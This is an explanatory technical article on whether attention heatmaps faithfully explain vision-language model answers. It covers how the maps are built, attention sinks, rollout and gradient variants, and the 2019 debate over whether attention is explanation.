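# Attention maps as explanations of vision-language models, and why an answer can change when the map does not

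## What an attention map shows

A vision-language model takes an image and text, usually a question, and produces text in reply. It uses attention weights, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much each position in the model draws from each part of the input. An attention map is a heatmap of the weights on the image, laid over the image and bright where the weights are large. Researchers publish these maps, and developers show them to users, as explanations of the model's answers.

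A user asks a vision-language model whether the heart in a chest X-ray is enlarged. The model answers "cardiomegaly present" (cardiomegaly means an enlarged heart), and the heatmap highlights the heart. A viewer will usually conclude that the model examined the heart and based its answer on what it found there. *Attention Without Grounding* (Sadanandan and Behzadan, 2026) starts from this case and calls the heatmap reassuring, but distinguishes reassurance from evidence. The viewer's conclusion follows only if the model uses the image and its attention falls on the regions that change the answer when hidden. The heatmap doesn't show whether either condition holds. The heart is in roughly the same place on almost every frontal chest X-ray, so a map that highlighted that place on every film, whatever the question, would look just as good.

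Viewers do draw the conclusion. A radiologist in *Expert Perspectives on Transparency and Trust in AI-Based Clinical Decision Support Systems* valued the heatmap "because I can see what it saw". In *Algorithmic transparency and interpretability measures improve radiologists' performance in BI-RADS 4 classification*, a study of suspicious breast findings, radiologists reported that a plausible heatmap together with a stated certainty of 70–80% made them revise their first decision. (The heatmap alone had not significantly raised their accuracy, and it came from an image classifier, an older and simpler kind of model that outputs a category instead of text.)

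### From image to answer

The model first cuts the image into a grid of patches. An image encoder turns the patches into vectors, and a small adapter converts those vectors into image tokens, which are in the format that the language part of the model uses for words. *Look Where You Say You're Looking* (Berger, Chechik and Dalal, 2026) points out that each image token keeps its correspondence to a patch. This correspondence makes it possible to draw a map. It is only approximate, though, because the encoder processes all the patches jointly, so the token for one patch also carries some information about the others.

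The model then joins the image tokens and word tokens into a single sequence. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* (2026) gives the order as the image, then the question, then any of the answer the model has already produced. Each position can gather information only from itself and the positions before it.

This sequence passes through a stack of layers, each with several attention heads. At a given position, a head computes a query vector q. For every position i that it can read, it also has a key vector k_i and a value vector v_i. It compares the query with each key and turns the results into weights:

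a_i = exp(q·k_i / √d) / Σ_j exp(q·k_j / √d)

Here d is the length of the query and key vectors, and the whole operation goes by the name of softmax. It makes every weight positive and makes them add up to 1. If three positions have scaled scores of 2, 1 and 0, they get weights of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The head then outputs the weighted sum of the value vectors:

output = Σ_i a_i v_i

An attention map plots the attention weights a_i of the image tokens. It leaves out the value vectors v_i, which hold the content that the head passes on.

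LLaVA-Rad, a chest X-ray model that Zambrano Chaves, Huang and colleagues introduced in *Towards a clinically accessible radiology multimodal model* (2024), has 32 layers of 32 heads and divides each image into a 37 × 37 grid of tokens. For every word it writes, there are therefore 1,024 maps to choose from, each with 1,369 weights.

The steps after the heads matter as much for reading a map. Each position has a running vector, called the residual stream. Each layer multiplies its heads' outputs by another matrix and adds the result to this vector. A feed-forward block (a multilayer perceptron, or MLP) processes each position separately and adds its own output, and the next layer starts from the sum. At the end, the model multiplies the final vector by a matrix with one row per vocabulary item, which gives every candidate for the next word a score. On a yes/no question, the answer changes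 when the margin, the score for "yes" minus the score for "no", changes sign.

Mann, Saravanan and colleagues (2026), in *Where Reliability Lives in Vision–Language Models*, measured how much the MLP blocks contributed to the growth in the correct answer's lead over its nearest rival, at the depth where the image's contribution peaks. The MLP share was 82.1% in LLaVA-1.5-7B, 68.2% in Qwen2-VL-7B and 47.6% in PaliGemma-3B. MLP blocks have no attention weights, so attention maps leave out a good part of the processing that leads from image to answer. These figures do not mean that attention is unimportant, because the MLP blocks work on information that the attention heads have gathered.

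Papers use the term "cross-attention" in two senses. *Decoding the Multimodal Maze* (Kibria, Lafond and Arslan, 2025) defines it as attention in which the queries come from one sequence and the keys and values from another, so that words query only the image. Most current vision-language models instead run self-attention over image and text together, but papers often keep the older name. *Test-Time Computing for Referring Multimodal Large Language Models* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) joins the image and text tokens into one input and calls the attention between them cross-attention. Mann and colleagues use the term too.

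In true cross-attention, a head's weights on the image add up to 1, but in joint self-attention the image shares that total with the words and may get very little of it. If one head gives the whole image 0.05 of its weight and another gives it 0.95, in the same proportions from patch to patch, their maps look identical once each is rescaled so that its brightest patch is red. *Patch-wise semantic enrichment via residual rotation for vision-language models* (2026), which overlays attention maps from the small model Qwen3.5-2B, warns that colour shows how attention is divided within one map and can't be used to compare how much two models rely on the image.

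### Four claims people draw from a map

The attention weights of one head at one position show only how much of each value vector goes into that head's output. People read much more into the map and tend to conflate four different claims.

The most modest claim is that the model read information from the bright region. For a single head this is close to true by definition, but it covers only direct reading. The words of the question come after the image, so they can take in image information in early layers, and the answer position can then read it from those words. *Angular Supervision for Visual Object Grounding in Autoregressive Vision-Language Models* (Esmaeilkhani and Latecki, 2026) cites earlier work in which image information moved into word tokens in this way. A patch that is dark on the map from the answer position may therefore have contributed through the question's words.

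A stronger claim is that the bright region caused the answer. This is a statement about what would have happened otherwise: with the heart hidden, the margin would have moved. A map comes from one run on one image, and no second run is there to compare it with. The inference is common anyway. *Development of an automated, reliable, and clinically meaningful artificial intelligence (AI) tool* (2026) presents heatmaps from three image models on cardiac MRI scans, observes that they lie mostly over the heart, and takes this to suggest that cardiac features mainly drove the predictions. (Those maps come from Grad-CAM, a method that uses gradients instead of attention weights. The step from "bright here" to "driven by this" is the same.)

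Whether the answer is correct is separate from where the model attends and what its answer depends on. A model can attend to the heart, base its answer on the heart, and still label a normal heart enlarged. It can also answer correctly without the image because the correct answer is the usual one. Mann and colleagues use the term "Attention–Confidence Assumption" for the belief that a sharply focused map indicates a trustworthy answer. They note that this belief could be false even if attention is causally involved in the computation. In their tests, the sharpness of the map had almost no relation to correctness.

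A reader may also expect the answer to hold under a small change of input, such as when a second doctor words the question differently or the hospital exports the same film a little brighter. The map supports this expectation least, because it describes only the input it was computed from. Two runs could produce the same map and both answer "yes", one with a margin of +5 and the other with a margin of +0.1. A single rewording may change the second answer to "no", and a reader could not tell this from the map.

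An explanation is *faithful* if it shows what drove the model's answer and *plausible* if it looks right to a person. It can be either one without the other. Suppose a model judges the heart in an X-ray from a text label in the corner of the film. A faithful map would highlight the label, which would look absurd but would be useful because it exposes the problem. If the map highlighted the heart instead, it would look plausible and hide the problem.

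Asking experts whether a map looks sensible measures plausibility. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful* finds that heatmaps are the kind of explanation studied most often, and that studies evaluate them mainly through clinicians' perceptions and report little about their effect on decisions. When a medical imaging paper cites evidence that heatmaps work, it therefore helps to check which of the two properties was measured. *A Review of Machine Learning Approaches to Eye Disease Detection* similarly distinguishes methods that show only where a model attends from methods that probe what determines its decision, such as finding the smallest change to the image that would reverse it.

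### How people use the maps

Attention is widely used to explain models. Kibria and colleagues reviewed 55 studies from January 2020 to January 2024 on explaining attention-based models, most of which combine several kinds of input. They found that attention-based techniques were the most common form of explanation and that the evaluation of explanations was largely unsystematic. At least three of the studies, on health records, hospital discharge summaries and proteins, show attention weights but don't specify exactly how the heads were combined or the scores computed. Among papers on vision-language models from late 2026, Berger and colleagues write that attention weights often serve as a proxy for what a model is focusing on, and they reward a model in training when its attention matches the objects its reasoning mentions. Esmaeilkhani and Latecki call the maps a common but unstable diagnostic,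 since they can be diffuse and can vary greatly between layers and heads.

Medical papers often use an attention map to explain an error. Chang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Focus on What Matters*, show a brain MRI with a tumour for which the model LLaVA-Med answered "Alzheimer's disease". Their map, averaged over all heads and layers, is dim over the tumour and bright over irrelevant background, which they interpret as a bias in attention that limits the model. *Visual Alignment of Medical Vision-Language Models for Grounded Radiology Report Generation* (2025) gives a similar explanation for chest X-rays. The original model attends to irrelevant regions and reports no visible abnormalities, while a retrained one attends to a tighter region and names the correct findings. Yet the retrained model's map also has bright areas at the base of the X-ray that the paper describes as unimportant.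 It is hard to know from single examples what would count against this kind of explanation, because a stray bright patch is taken as support when the answer is wrong and as a minor flaw when it is right.

*Large Vision-Language Models Get Lost in Attention* (2026) measures how much of the attention between image patches passes through the region relevant to the question. It reports an average of 13.1% for correct answers and 4.2% for incorrect ones. The difference could arise because poor attention causes errors, or because hard images cause both poor attention and errors, and the comparison cannot distinguish between these explanations.

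Zambrano Chaves and colleagues reported how they chose the attention map for LLaVA-Rad. They looked through the model's layers and heads and found that different ones attended to quite different regions of the image. Averaging all the heads of the 20th layer generally gave the most coherent and relevant focus, though not always. They presented the resulting maps as demonstrating the model's ability to focus on relevant image regions, but also called for a more exhaustive evaluation of such methods. A map's relevance is weak evidence about the model if the layer was chosen because its maps looked relevant to people. When Sadanandan and Behzadan later put yes/no questions to the same model, 99.1% of its answers stayed the same without the image.

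Wu and colleagues defend the practice by arguing that a model's output depends on the image and the prompt, so once the prompt is fixed, some parts of the image must affect the output more than others. They show that when the question is about the colour of a hat, attention from the word "hat" lands on the hat. They conclude that the map "models the influence of visual tokens on the output".

What makes this more than an appeal to a good-looking picture is that they also intervene. A user marks a region r, and their method pushes the model's attention into it by minimising

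E = (1 − Σ_{i in r} A_i / Σ_i A_i)²

where A_i is the weight on image token i, averaged over the words of the prompt and over layers. E reaches zero when all the attention on the image lies inside the region. They report that the answers then follow the region the user marked.

This is good evidence that one can steer an answer by a route that passes through attention, but it does not establish the claim about influence, for two reasons. First, the method adds a learned adjustment to the image tokens, from which the heads compute both keys and values. The intervention therefore changes the content that the heads combine as well as the weight each piece gets, so its success cannot be attributed to the attention weights alone. When the team edited those weights directly, a small change failed to control the answer and a large one damaged the model's language, so they abandoned direct editing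 as not viable. Second, an ordinary run involves no steering. The brightest patch may not have influenced the answer in such a run, even if forcing attention onto a hat can change the answer.

Making an attention map also requires access to the model's internals. Mann and colleagues worked with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and attached hooks, small pieces of code that copy out the attention weights as the model runs. Research on attention maps relies heavily on such models, many of them with 3 to 8 billion parameters. Even downloadable weights don't guarantee access. CheXagent-2-3b, a chest X-ray specialist, does not expose the attention between its text and the image, so Sadanandan and Behzadan had to test it by hiding regions of the image instead. A model behind a commercial interface typically returns only text, perhaps with some word probabilities. Anyone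 who wants to explain its answers has to work from inputs and outputs, for which Kibria and colleagues describe general-purpose methods such as LIME and SHAP. If such a model draws a box or a heatmap on request, the drawing is another output, not a record of its attention weights.

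## Producing the map: which words, layers and heads

A heatmap reduces a large set of weights, such as LLaVA-Rad's 1,024 maps per word, to one picture. Whoever draws it has to choose which text position to read from, which layers and heads to include, and how to turn the result into colours. These choices can move the brightest patch to a different part of the image, so readers need to know them before interpreting the map.

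### Which word to read from

For a short answer, the usual choice is the last position of the prompt. This position can read the image and the whole question, and the model computes the first word of its answer there. If that word is "yes" or "no", the margin comes from this position. Kang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Your Large Vision-Language Model Only Needs A Few Attention Heads*, read the last position of a description for a similar reason: information from the whole sentence collects there. (In a chat model, the last position usually holds a formatting marker that opens the model's turn. The last word of the question is a different position and can give a different map.)

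A longer answer offers many positions from which to take a map. In *Attending to Multimodal Generation One Token at a Time*, Gupta, Gandhi and Tapaswi (2026) asked four models of 0.5 to 7 billion parameters to name the fruit in a photo and then solve an unrelated maths puzzle, all in one reply. Attention to the image peaked as the models produced the name of the fruit and fell when they produced the number. Blocking all information from the image at the fruit's name reduced accuracy on the fruit from about 65% to between 15% and 37%, depending on the model. Blocking it during the lead-in, "The fruit in the image is", did not reduce accuracy. A map for the word "image" in that lead-in would therefore show attention that the models did not need to name the fruit.

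It is also easy to be off by one position. The model chooses "strawberry" at the position of the preceding word, then takes "strawberry" as input at the next position. Gupta and colleagues found high attention to the image at both positions, but only the earlier one can have affected the choice of "strawberry".

Those measurements add up all the attention on the image, but where the attention falls also changes from word to word. Wahba, Iyengar and colleagues (2026) show this in *WISH* with a method that makes a separate map for each word. One model's photo caption began "A woman wearing a green vest" and ended "leads a horse." The map for the opening "A" highlights the woman and the map for the "a" before "horse" highlights the horse, although in each case the model had not yet produced the noun. To test this, the team covered the regions highlighted for words that introduce nouns, such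 as "a" and "on". Covering the region for a noun's own introductory word lowered the noun's probability more than covering the regions for the other introductory words. This held on average for all seven mapping methods they tried, including plain attention.

An average over the whole caption would highlight both the woman and the horse without explaining either word in particular. Averaging is also a problem for "Yes, the heart is enlarged," where the decision came at "Yes". The map for "heart" may highlight the heart simply because the word names it, and could do so equally in "No, the heart is not enlarged." Averaging makes more sense for a free description, where no single word carries the answer, but one can still keep the maps separate, as Hutchinson, Mehdaoui and Madhyastha (2026) do in *Attention-Guided Saliency Maps for Interpreting Visualization Literacy in VLMs*.

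*Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* recommends taking the map from a word in the prompt instead of the answer, because the words a model has already produced can distort the maps of later ones. In its example, the query is a duck's neck, but the map taken from the answer highlights the wing. A prompt word avoids this problem because its context is fixed. However, the model computes that word's attention before it produces any answer. The map therefore shows where the model links the word to the image, which helps with finding objects, but it gives little information about how the model chose between "yes" and "no".

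### Which layers and heads to include

The simplest map averages everything:

M_i = (1 / LH) Σ_l Σ_h a_i^(l,h)

Here L is the number of layers, H is the number of heads per layer, and a_i^(l,h) is the weight that the chosen position gives to image token i in head h of layer l. Hutchinson and colleagues average over all layers and heads in this way. Gupta and colleagues use the same average, then sum the weights over the image tokens to get a total for the image. The formula has no settings that someone could tune to make the map look convincing.

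The weakness of averaging across heads is that it mixes heads that do different jobs. Kang and colleagues found that the average maps of LLaVA-1.5-7B were sparse and noisy, even though a few heads clearly picked out the described object. Most heads put little of their attention weight on the image.

How much the map depends on the question also varies by layer. Song and Yoo (2026), in *SAGE*, gave a model three prompts about the same photo. In the early and final layers, attention fell on nearly the same spots each time. In the middle layers, it moved to the menu board when the prompt asked for the price of an espresso, and to the wall clock when it asked for the time. Zhang, Martin and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen*, likewise took the map from two layers near the middle of the model, where it changes most with the question.

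This is a good argument for middle layers if the aim is to see how the question directs attention, but a weaker one if the aim is to find everything that influenced the answer. A layer that attends to the same patches for every question may still pass on something the answer needs. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* uses the last layer, which looks like a poor choice given what Song and Yoo found. It may compensate by subtracting the average map of two neighbouring formatting markers and setting negative values to zero, which should largely remove patches that are bright for every position.

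It is best to choose the range of layers on separate images before looking at the maps to be interpreted, so that the choice can't be influenced by how sensible those maps look.

### From weights to a picture

The combined weights are usually small, so the next step is to rescale them. Dividing by their sum gives each patch's share of the attention on the image. Min-max scaling subtracts the smallest weight and divides by the range, so the largest weight becomes 1. Both methods discard the total weight on the image, which is worth reporting separately.

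Another option is to subtract a baseline. Gupta and colleagues found that the first position in the input received about 0.3 of the attention in one model, although blocking it did not lower accuracy. They therefore averaged the attention to each part of the input over all steps and samples, subtracted that average, and analyzed what remained. One could do the same for each patch of a single image by averaging over many questions.

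The next step is to enlarge the map from the patch grid to the size of the image. Bilinear interpolation blends neighbouring values into smooth blobs, which can suggest finer detail than the grid contains. Some methods also filter the map. Wahba and colleagues replace each value with the median of its 3 × 3 neighbourhood, which removes isolated bright patches. Without this filter, their maps overlapped less with the named objects. But such a filter can also remove real evidence that fits in one patch, such as a small fracture or a printed letter.

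A threshold turns the map into a region. A common rule keeps every patch above the map's mean. Otsu's method instead picks the threshold that best separates the values into a high and a low group. The mean rule marks a region on any map that isn't perfectly uniform, so a marked region doesn't show that the attention was concentrated.

An invented example shows how much these steps can matter. Suppose a model has assessed the heart in a chest X-ray that has a text label in one corner, and two of the model's heads attend to the image as follows.

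| | Heart | Lungs | Text label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head 1 (0.10 of its weight on the image) | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Head 2 (0.60 of its weight on the image) | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Average of the raw weights | 0.10 | 0.095 | 0.155 |
| Average after rescaling each head to a total of 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

The raw average is defensible because a head that reads more from the image counts for more. Rescaling first is also defensible because each head's spatial pattern then counts equally, so no single head dominates. The first map is brightest on the label and the second on the heart. With a threshold at the mean, the first marks only the label and the second only the heart. The first map would alarm a radiologist and the second would reassure them, although both come from the same weights in the same run. Nothing in the weights shows which map is closer to what drove the answer. Finding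 out requires hiding the label and the heart in turn to see how the answer changes.

### Attention sinks

Some patches are bright whatever the question. *See What You Are Told* (Kang, Kim and colleagues, 2025) found that in LLaVA-1.5-7B, the same few image tokens drew high attention from both "knife" and "cup", though they were unrelated to either word. The paper calls these tokens visual attention sinks. The name comes from language models, which give a lot of weight to positions with little meaning, such as the marker that begins the text.

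These tokens have a recognisable signature. A few fixed coordinates of their running vector hold extremely large values. In LLaVA-1.5-7B they are coordinates 1415 and 2533, the same ones as in the marker that begins the text. For a token with vector x of length D, the test is

φ(x) = max_{d in S} |x_d| / √((1/D) Σ_d x_d²)

where S is the set of those coordinates. The team counts the token as a sink if φ is at least 20. Location is a much poorer guide. Among the sinks, 90.5% lay in the background on one dataset, but so did 82.9% of all image tokens. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* (2026) adds that the tokens start to behave as sinks only after layer 2, although they are already nearly identical from image to image when they enter the language part of the model.

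Zhang and colleagues propose a different test, based on keys. They subtract the average image key from a token's key and from the key of the text position that acts as a sink, then check whether the two results point in the same direction. This test separated sinks from other image tokens almost perfectly in every model that had sinks. The overall size of the running vector, a cruder measure related to the φ test, failed badly in some model families. The team also created sinks by giving eight random patches the text sink's key, and those patches then drew 91% to 97% of the attention on the image.

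The share of attention that goes to sinks varies by model. Zhang and colleagues counted a token as a sink if it lay outside the object in the question and received at least 100 times the attention it would get from an even split. At the layer where sinks were strongest, they received roughly a quarter to four fifths of the attention on the image in seven of ten models, and at most 12% in the other three. In Qwen3-VL-8B, about four tokens per image received 66%. InternVL3-8B and InternVL3.5-8B share an image encoder but have different language models, and their sinks received 2% and 24% respectively. This suggests that the language model largely determines whether sinks appear.

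Removing sinks often changes the map a great deal and the answers very little. Kang and colleagues blocked attention from the text to the sink tokens and saw little effect on performance, whereas blocking the same number of random image tokens caused a significant drop. Zhang and colleagues left the tokens in place and changed only their keys, so that they no longer attracted attention. In four models with clear sinks, 94% to 99% of answers stayed the same, and the freed attention went to the text sink rather than the rest of the image. The brightest patch was never on the object in the question before the change, but afterwards it was there on 16% to 72% of images, depending on the model. The answers changed little because sinks have small value vectors. Sinks held 29% to 77% of the attention on the image but supplied only 3% to 16% of the size of the attention output.

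The brightest part of the map contributes almost nothing in this case, but that isn't true of every model. Most layers of Gemma-4 attend only to a window of nearby positions, which usually excludes the text sink. Image tokens act as sinks instead, and their value vectors are of ordinary size. Removing them changed between 4% and 22% of the answers in the three versions tested, and it didn't clean up the map. In Qwen3-VL-2B, whose sinks are weak, the same edit lowered accuracy by seven points until the team confined it to the upper three quarters of the layers. Anyone who cleans a map this way should check that the model's answers stay the same.

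Researchers disagree about whether a related group of tokens, which already stand out in the image encoder, helps guide the output. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (2025) reports that these tokens receive an average attention weight of 0.0113 in LLaVA-7B, against 0.0015 for ordinary image tokens, and takes this as evidence that they do. *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?* finds that the language part makes little use of them. High attention alone cannot settle the question, because the sinks that arise in the language part receive a similar weight in the same comparison (0.0127), and sinks of that kind contributed almost nothing in Kang and colleagues' tests.

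Min-max scaling sets a map's colours by its brightest patch, so one strong sink can leave the rest of the image dark. Two maps that share a sink can also look alike even if they differ everywhere else.

### Rollout, gradients and relevancy propagation

Averaging counts only what the chosen position reads directly from the image. *Attention rollout* also counts what reaches it through other positions. It first averages the heads of each layer l into one matrix A_l, whose rows are the reading positions and whose columns are the positions they read. Each position also carries its own content forward in the residual stream, so rollout mixes in the identity matrix I, usually in equal parts:

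Â_l = ½ A_l + ½ I

It then multiplies the layers' matrices together, R = Â_L ⋯ Â_2 Â_1. The map is the row of R for the chosen position, restricted to the image tokens.

An example model has two layers and three positions: one patch, one question word and the answer position. In layer 1, the word gives 0.8 of its attention to the patch and 0.2 to itself, while the answer position gives 0.1 to the patch, 0.2 to the word and 0.7 to itself. In layer 2, the answer position gives 0.1 to the patch, 0.6 to the word and 0.3 to itself. The answer position's average attention to the patch across the two layers is 0.1. Rollout instead adds up three routes from the patch to the answer position: 0.05 directly in layer 2, 0.30 × 0.40 = 0.12 through the word, and 0.65 × 0.05 ≈ 0.03 directly in layer 1. More than half of the total, about 0.20, comes through the word.

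Rollout therefore accounts for the indirect reading that a plain map misses. But it treats the weights as amounts of content and ignores the value vectors and the MLP blocks. A sink's weight can also build up in the product if it draws attention in many layers. *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* (2025) tried multiplying layers but went back to adding them because the sum "captured more interesting artifacts", which is a judgement about how the maps look. *Listening makes Vision Clear for VLMs* found that rollout over the last three layers put 2.5% of the map's intensity on the target part of the object, compared with 9.7% for the paper's own method.

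*Gradient-weighted attention* asks how much each weight matters to a particular output. The version in *Probing the Visualization Literacy of Vision Language Models* is

M_i = Σ_l Σ_h a_i^(l,h) · max(0, ∂y / ∂a_i^(l,h))

where y is the model's score for the word to be explained. The gradient ∂y/∂a_i says how fast that score would rise if the head gave patch i slightly more weight. Since a head's output is Σ_i a_i v_i, the gradient depends on the value vector v_i, which a plain attention map leaves out. A sink with a weight of 0.40 and a gradient of 0.1 gets 0.04, while a patch on the heart with a weight of 0.05 and a gradient of 4 gets 0.20.

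On a yes/no question, the margin for y is a better choice than the score for "yes", because a patch that raises both scores equally doesn't favour either answer. The method has two limits: the max(0, …) step drops patches that count against the answer, and a gradient describes the effect of a tiny change in a weight, whereas hiding a patch is a large change. *Hallucination Begins Where Saliency Drops* also combines weights with gradients, mainly to measure how strongly each new word depends on the words before it. It argues that attention weights alone can't reliably separate hallucinated output from correct output.

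*Relevancy propagation* joins the two ideas. It starts with R equal to the identity matrix and goes through the layers in order. At each layer it multiplies every attention weight by its gradient, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads to get a matrix Ā. It then updates

R ← R + Ā R

A route from a patch to the answer position now counts only if every reading step along it has some weight and would raise the score. Wahba and colleagues include this method in their comparison as Chefer-CAM, and its results against simpler gradient weighting were mixed.

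### Selecting a few heads

If most heads have little to do with the object in question, one can leave them out. Kang and colleagues look for heads that reliably locate objects, using 1,000 pairs of an image and a description. For each pair, they first keep the heads that give the image enough of their weight. In LLaVA-1.5-7B the cut-off is 0.24. They then measure how compact each remaining map is. They mark the patches above the map's mean, group touching patches into clusters and compute the spatial entropy

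H = −Σ_n p_n log p_n

where p_n is cluster n's share of the marked patches. A single cluster gives 0, two equal clusters give 0.69, and many scattered ones give more. For each pair they note the ten heads with the lowest entropy, and the heads that come up most often over all pairs are the "localization heads". To make a map for a new image, they smooth the maps of the top three and add them.

Three heads were enough for LLaVA-1.5-7B to locate the described object in 86.5% of cases on a standard benchmark, by the usual criterion that the predicted and true boxes overlap by at least half. Using five heads instead of three lowered the average score of ten models on a related outlining task from 67.1 to 58.9. Choosing heads separately for each image by the same two criteria, rather than fixing them in advance, lowered the success rate of the 13-billion-parameter version from 87.2% to 67.4%,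 because a compact map can be centered on the wrong part of the image.

These results show that the model contains good information about where the object is. Whether an answer depends on the heads that carry this information is another matter, and Wahba and colleagues select heads by their effect on the word instead. They estimate how far the word's score would fall if a head could no longer read the image. The score is the one the model would give the word if it stopped at that head's layer. Doing this by actual blocking would take a separate computation for every head and word, so they use gradients. For image token j with weight a_j and gradient G_j, they compute

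C_j = a_j (G_j − Ḡ)

where Ḡ is the average gradient over all the positions the head can read, weighted by attention. The subtraction is there because blocking a patch passes its weight on to the other positions, so the patch matters only for what it adds beyond them. The head's score is then

s = Σ_j C_j / (1 − Σ_j a_j)

with both sums over the image tokens whose C_j is positive. The team ranks all heads by s and cuts the list where the scores level off. For the word "sheep" in one LLaVA-1.5-7B caption, this kept 71 of 1,024 heads. The heatmap combines the positive gradients of the selected heads, so strictly speaking it is no longer a map of attention weights.

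To check the selection, the team blocked the chosen heads from attending to the image and measured the probability of the word. Its logarithm fell by 0.21 to 0.88 on one set of photos and by 0.53 to 1.75 on another, depending on the model. A fall of 0.88 cuts a probability to about 41% of what it was. Blocking the same number of random heads changed the logarithm by at most 0.04. The test somewhat favours WISH, which also bases its selection on blocking. The team also chose heads by how much of their attention fell on the object, using outlines that people had drawn. On average, blocking those heads had at most 37% of the effect of blocking WISH's, so a head can attend closely to the right object and still have little influence on the word the model produces.

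## What it takes for attention to explain a decision

In 2019, three papers on text classifiers examined whether attention weights explain a model's decisions, and researchers still argue about attention maps in the terms those papers set. The classifiers were much simpler than a vision-language model. An encoder turns each word of a text into a vector, a single attention layer gives each vector a weight a_i, and the model adds up the weighted vectors. If the output layer is linear and there are two classes, the score (leaving out a constant) is

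score = Σ_i a_i s_i

where s_i is the score that word i's vector would produce if it had all the weight. Call s_i the word's push. In a film review, a positive push counts toward "good review" and a negative one toward "bad review". Each text gets only one set of weights, so nobody has to choose among layers and heads. If attention weights explain decisions anywhere, they have a good chance of doing so here.

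### Different weights, same prediction

Jain and Wallace (2019) argue in *Attention is not Explanation* that, for attention to explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of importance and different weights should lead to different predictions. Their texts included film reviews, tweets, news articles and hospital discharge summaries. Their main encoder was a BiLSTM, a recurrent network that reads the text in both directions, so each word's vector can contain information from all the other words.

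"Attention is not Explanation" compared attention weights with two other measures of each word's importance. The gradient measures how steeply the prediction changes with the word while the attention stays fixed, and leave-one-out measures how much the prediction changes when the word is deleted. The paper compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical orders and 0 for unrelated ones. Across datasets and classes, the average τ ranged from 0.08 to 0.47 between attention and gradients, and from 0.05 to 0.44 between attention and leave-one-out. The gradient and leave-one-out measures generally agreed better with each other than either did with attention. Replacing the model's BiLSTM encoder with one that processes each word separately raised the agreement between attention and gradients to between 0.48 and 0.84. A likely reason for the poor agreement is therefore that the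 BiLSTM mixes information between words before the attention layer weights them.

For the second requirement, they kept the word vectors fixed and shuffled the weights 100 times per text. The prediction often changed very little, even when one word had held most of the weight. They then searched for the most different weights that would leave the prediction almost the same:

maximise JSD(a, a′) subject to |ŷ(a′) − ŷ(a)| ≤ ε

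The Jensen–Shannon divergence (JSD) is 0 for identical sets of weights and about 0.69 for sets with no overlap. For classification, ε was 0.01, so the predicted probability could move by at most one percentage point. For question answering, which has many possible answers, Jain and Wallace set ε to 0.05 and measured the change across all of them. For many texts, the search found weights whose JSD from the originals was close to the maximum. In one negative film review, the original weights highlighted "waste" and the alternative weights highlighted "was", yet the prediction was 0.01 both times. Jain and Wallace argue that the two words can't both be responsible for that prediction.

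The formula makes this less surprising, because moving weight between two words with the same push does not change the prediction, and an encoder that mixes the words tends to make their pushes similar. The one clear exception was predicting diabetes from a discharge summary. Different weights usually did change that prediction, probably because a few words in such a summary are strong evidence and no other words can replace them.

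### The reply

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but objected to the invented weights. Jain and Wallace had detached the weights from the part of the model that computes them and chosen new ones separately for each text. The film reviews averaged 179 words, so a typical review gave them 179 weights to adjust and only one score to preserve. They had not shown that a trained model would produce such weights. Besides, a second explanation doesn't refute the first, since attention may offer *an* explanation without offering the only one.

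The objection about detachment is strong against the claim that the alternative map is an equally good explanation, because the model never produced that map. It is much weaker against the claim that the prediction barely depends on the attention weights, because testing that claim requires changing the weights and holding everything else fixed, as Jain and Wallace did.

The simplest test Wiegreffe and Pinter proposed is to replace the learned attention weights with equal ones and retrain the model. When the task was to distinguish business news from world news, this lowered the F1 score (a measure of accuracy from 0 to 1 that balances missed cases against false alarms) only from 0.964 to 0.960. On the diabetes task, the score fell from 0.775 to 0.706. They excluded the news tasks from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it". A similar test for a vision-language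 model is to remove the image. LLaVA-Rad gave nearly all the same yes/no answers without the image, so a map of its attention to the image can explain very little about those answers.

They then trained eight models that differed only in their random starting values. The models' attention was similar for short film-review sentences but varied a good deal for patients without diabetes. That variation makes the large differences that Jain and Wallace found for those patients less impressive.

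Their most demanding test was to train a complete alternative model a to imitate the predictions of the original model b while attending to different words. For each text, training minimised

L = TVD(ŷ_a, ŷ_b) − λ KL(a_a ‖ a_b)

The first term is the distance between the two predictions, the second measures how far apart the two sets of attention weights are, and λ sets how much the second counts. A single model has to keep its predictions close to the original's while its attention differs, and it must do so for every text, so the weights can't be chosen separately for each one. Even so, with λ at 0.001, an alternative model for film reviews had an F1 score of 0.905, against 0.902 for the original. Its predictions differed from the original's by 0.022 on average, while its attention had a JSD of 0.615 from the original's, close to the maximum. Wiegreffe and Pinter therefore confirmed that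 very different attention can support the same predictions, though they also showed that the text-by-text search had made this look easier than it is.

Wiegreffe and Pinter then tested whether the alternative weights were a useful guide to which words matter. They built a simple network that processes each word in isolation, gave it one model's attention weights and trained the rest of it. On film reviews, the network scored 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights and 0.700 with the alternative model's weights. The alternative weights also scored lower than the original ones on two of the other three tasks, but not on the anemia task. They conclude that ordinary training teaches the attention layer something meaningful about which words matter.

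That is a fair conclusion about how useful the words are for the task, but it doesn't show that the weights are faithful. The alternative model classified reviews just as well while attending to words that were of little use on their own. Its encoder had presumably moved information from the useful words into the vectors of the words it attended to. A map from that model would correctly show which vectors it used but would mislead a viewer about which words had mattered.

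### Removing the items with the most attention

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a weaker requirement, that the weights rank the vectors reaching the attention layer by importance. They ignored whatever the encoder did earlier. They set selected weights to zero, rescaled the others to add up to 1 and ran the output layer again. The models assigned each text to one of five or ten topics or ratings, and the main model attended to whole sentences.

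Removing the sentence with the highest weight changed the decision more often than removing another sentence at random:

| Dataset | Highest-weighted sentence removed | Random other sentence removed |
|---|---|---|
| Yahoo Answers | 9.2% | 1.8% |
| IMDB | 14.4% | 3.6% |
| Amazon | 10.3% | 5.4% |
| Yelp | 10.4% | 3.4% |

So the highest weight is informative, but in 86% to 91% of texts the decision stayed the same without the sentence that a heatmap would have highlighted most. Serrano and Smith suggest that several sentences often contain the same evidence. For example, a question about sport may mention sport more than once.

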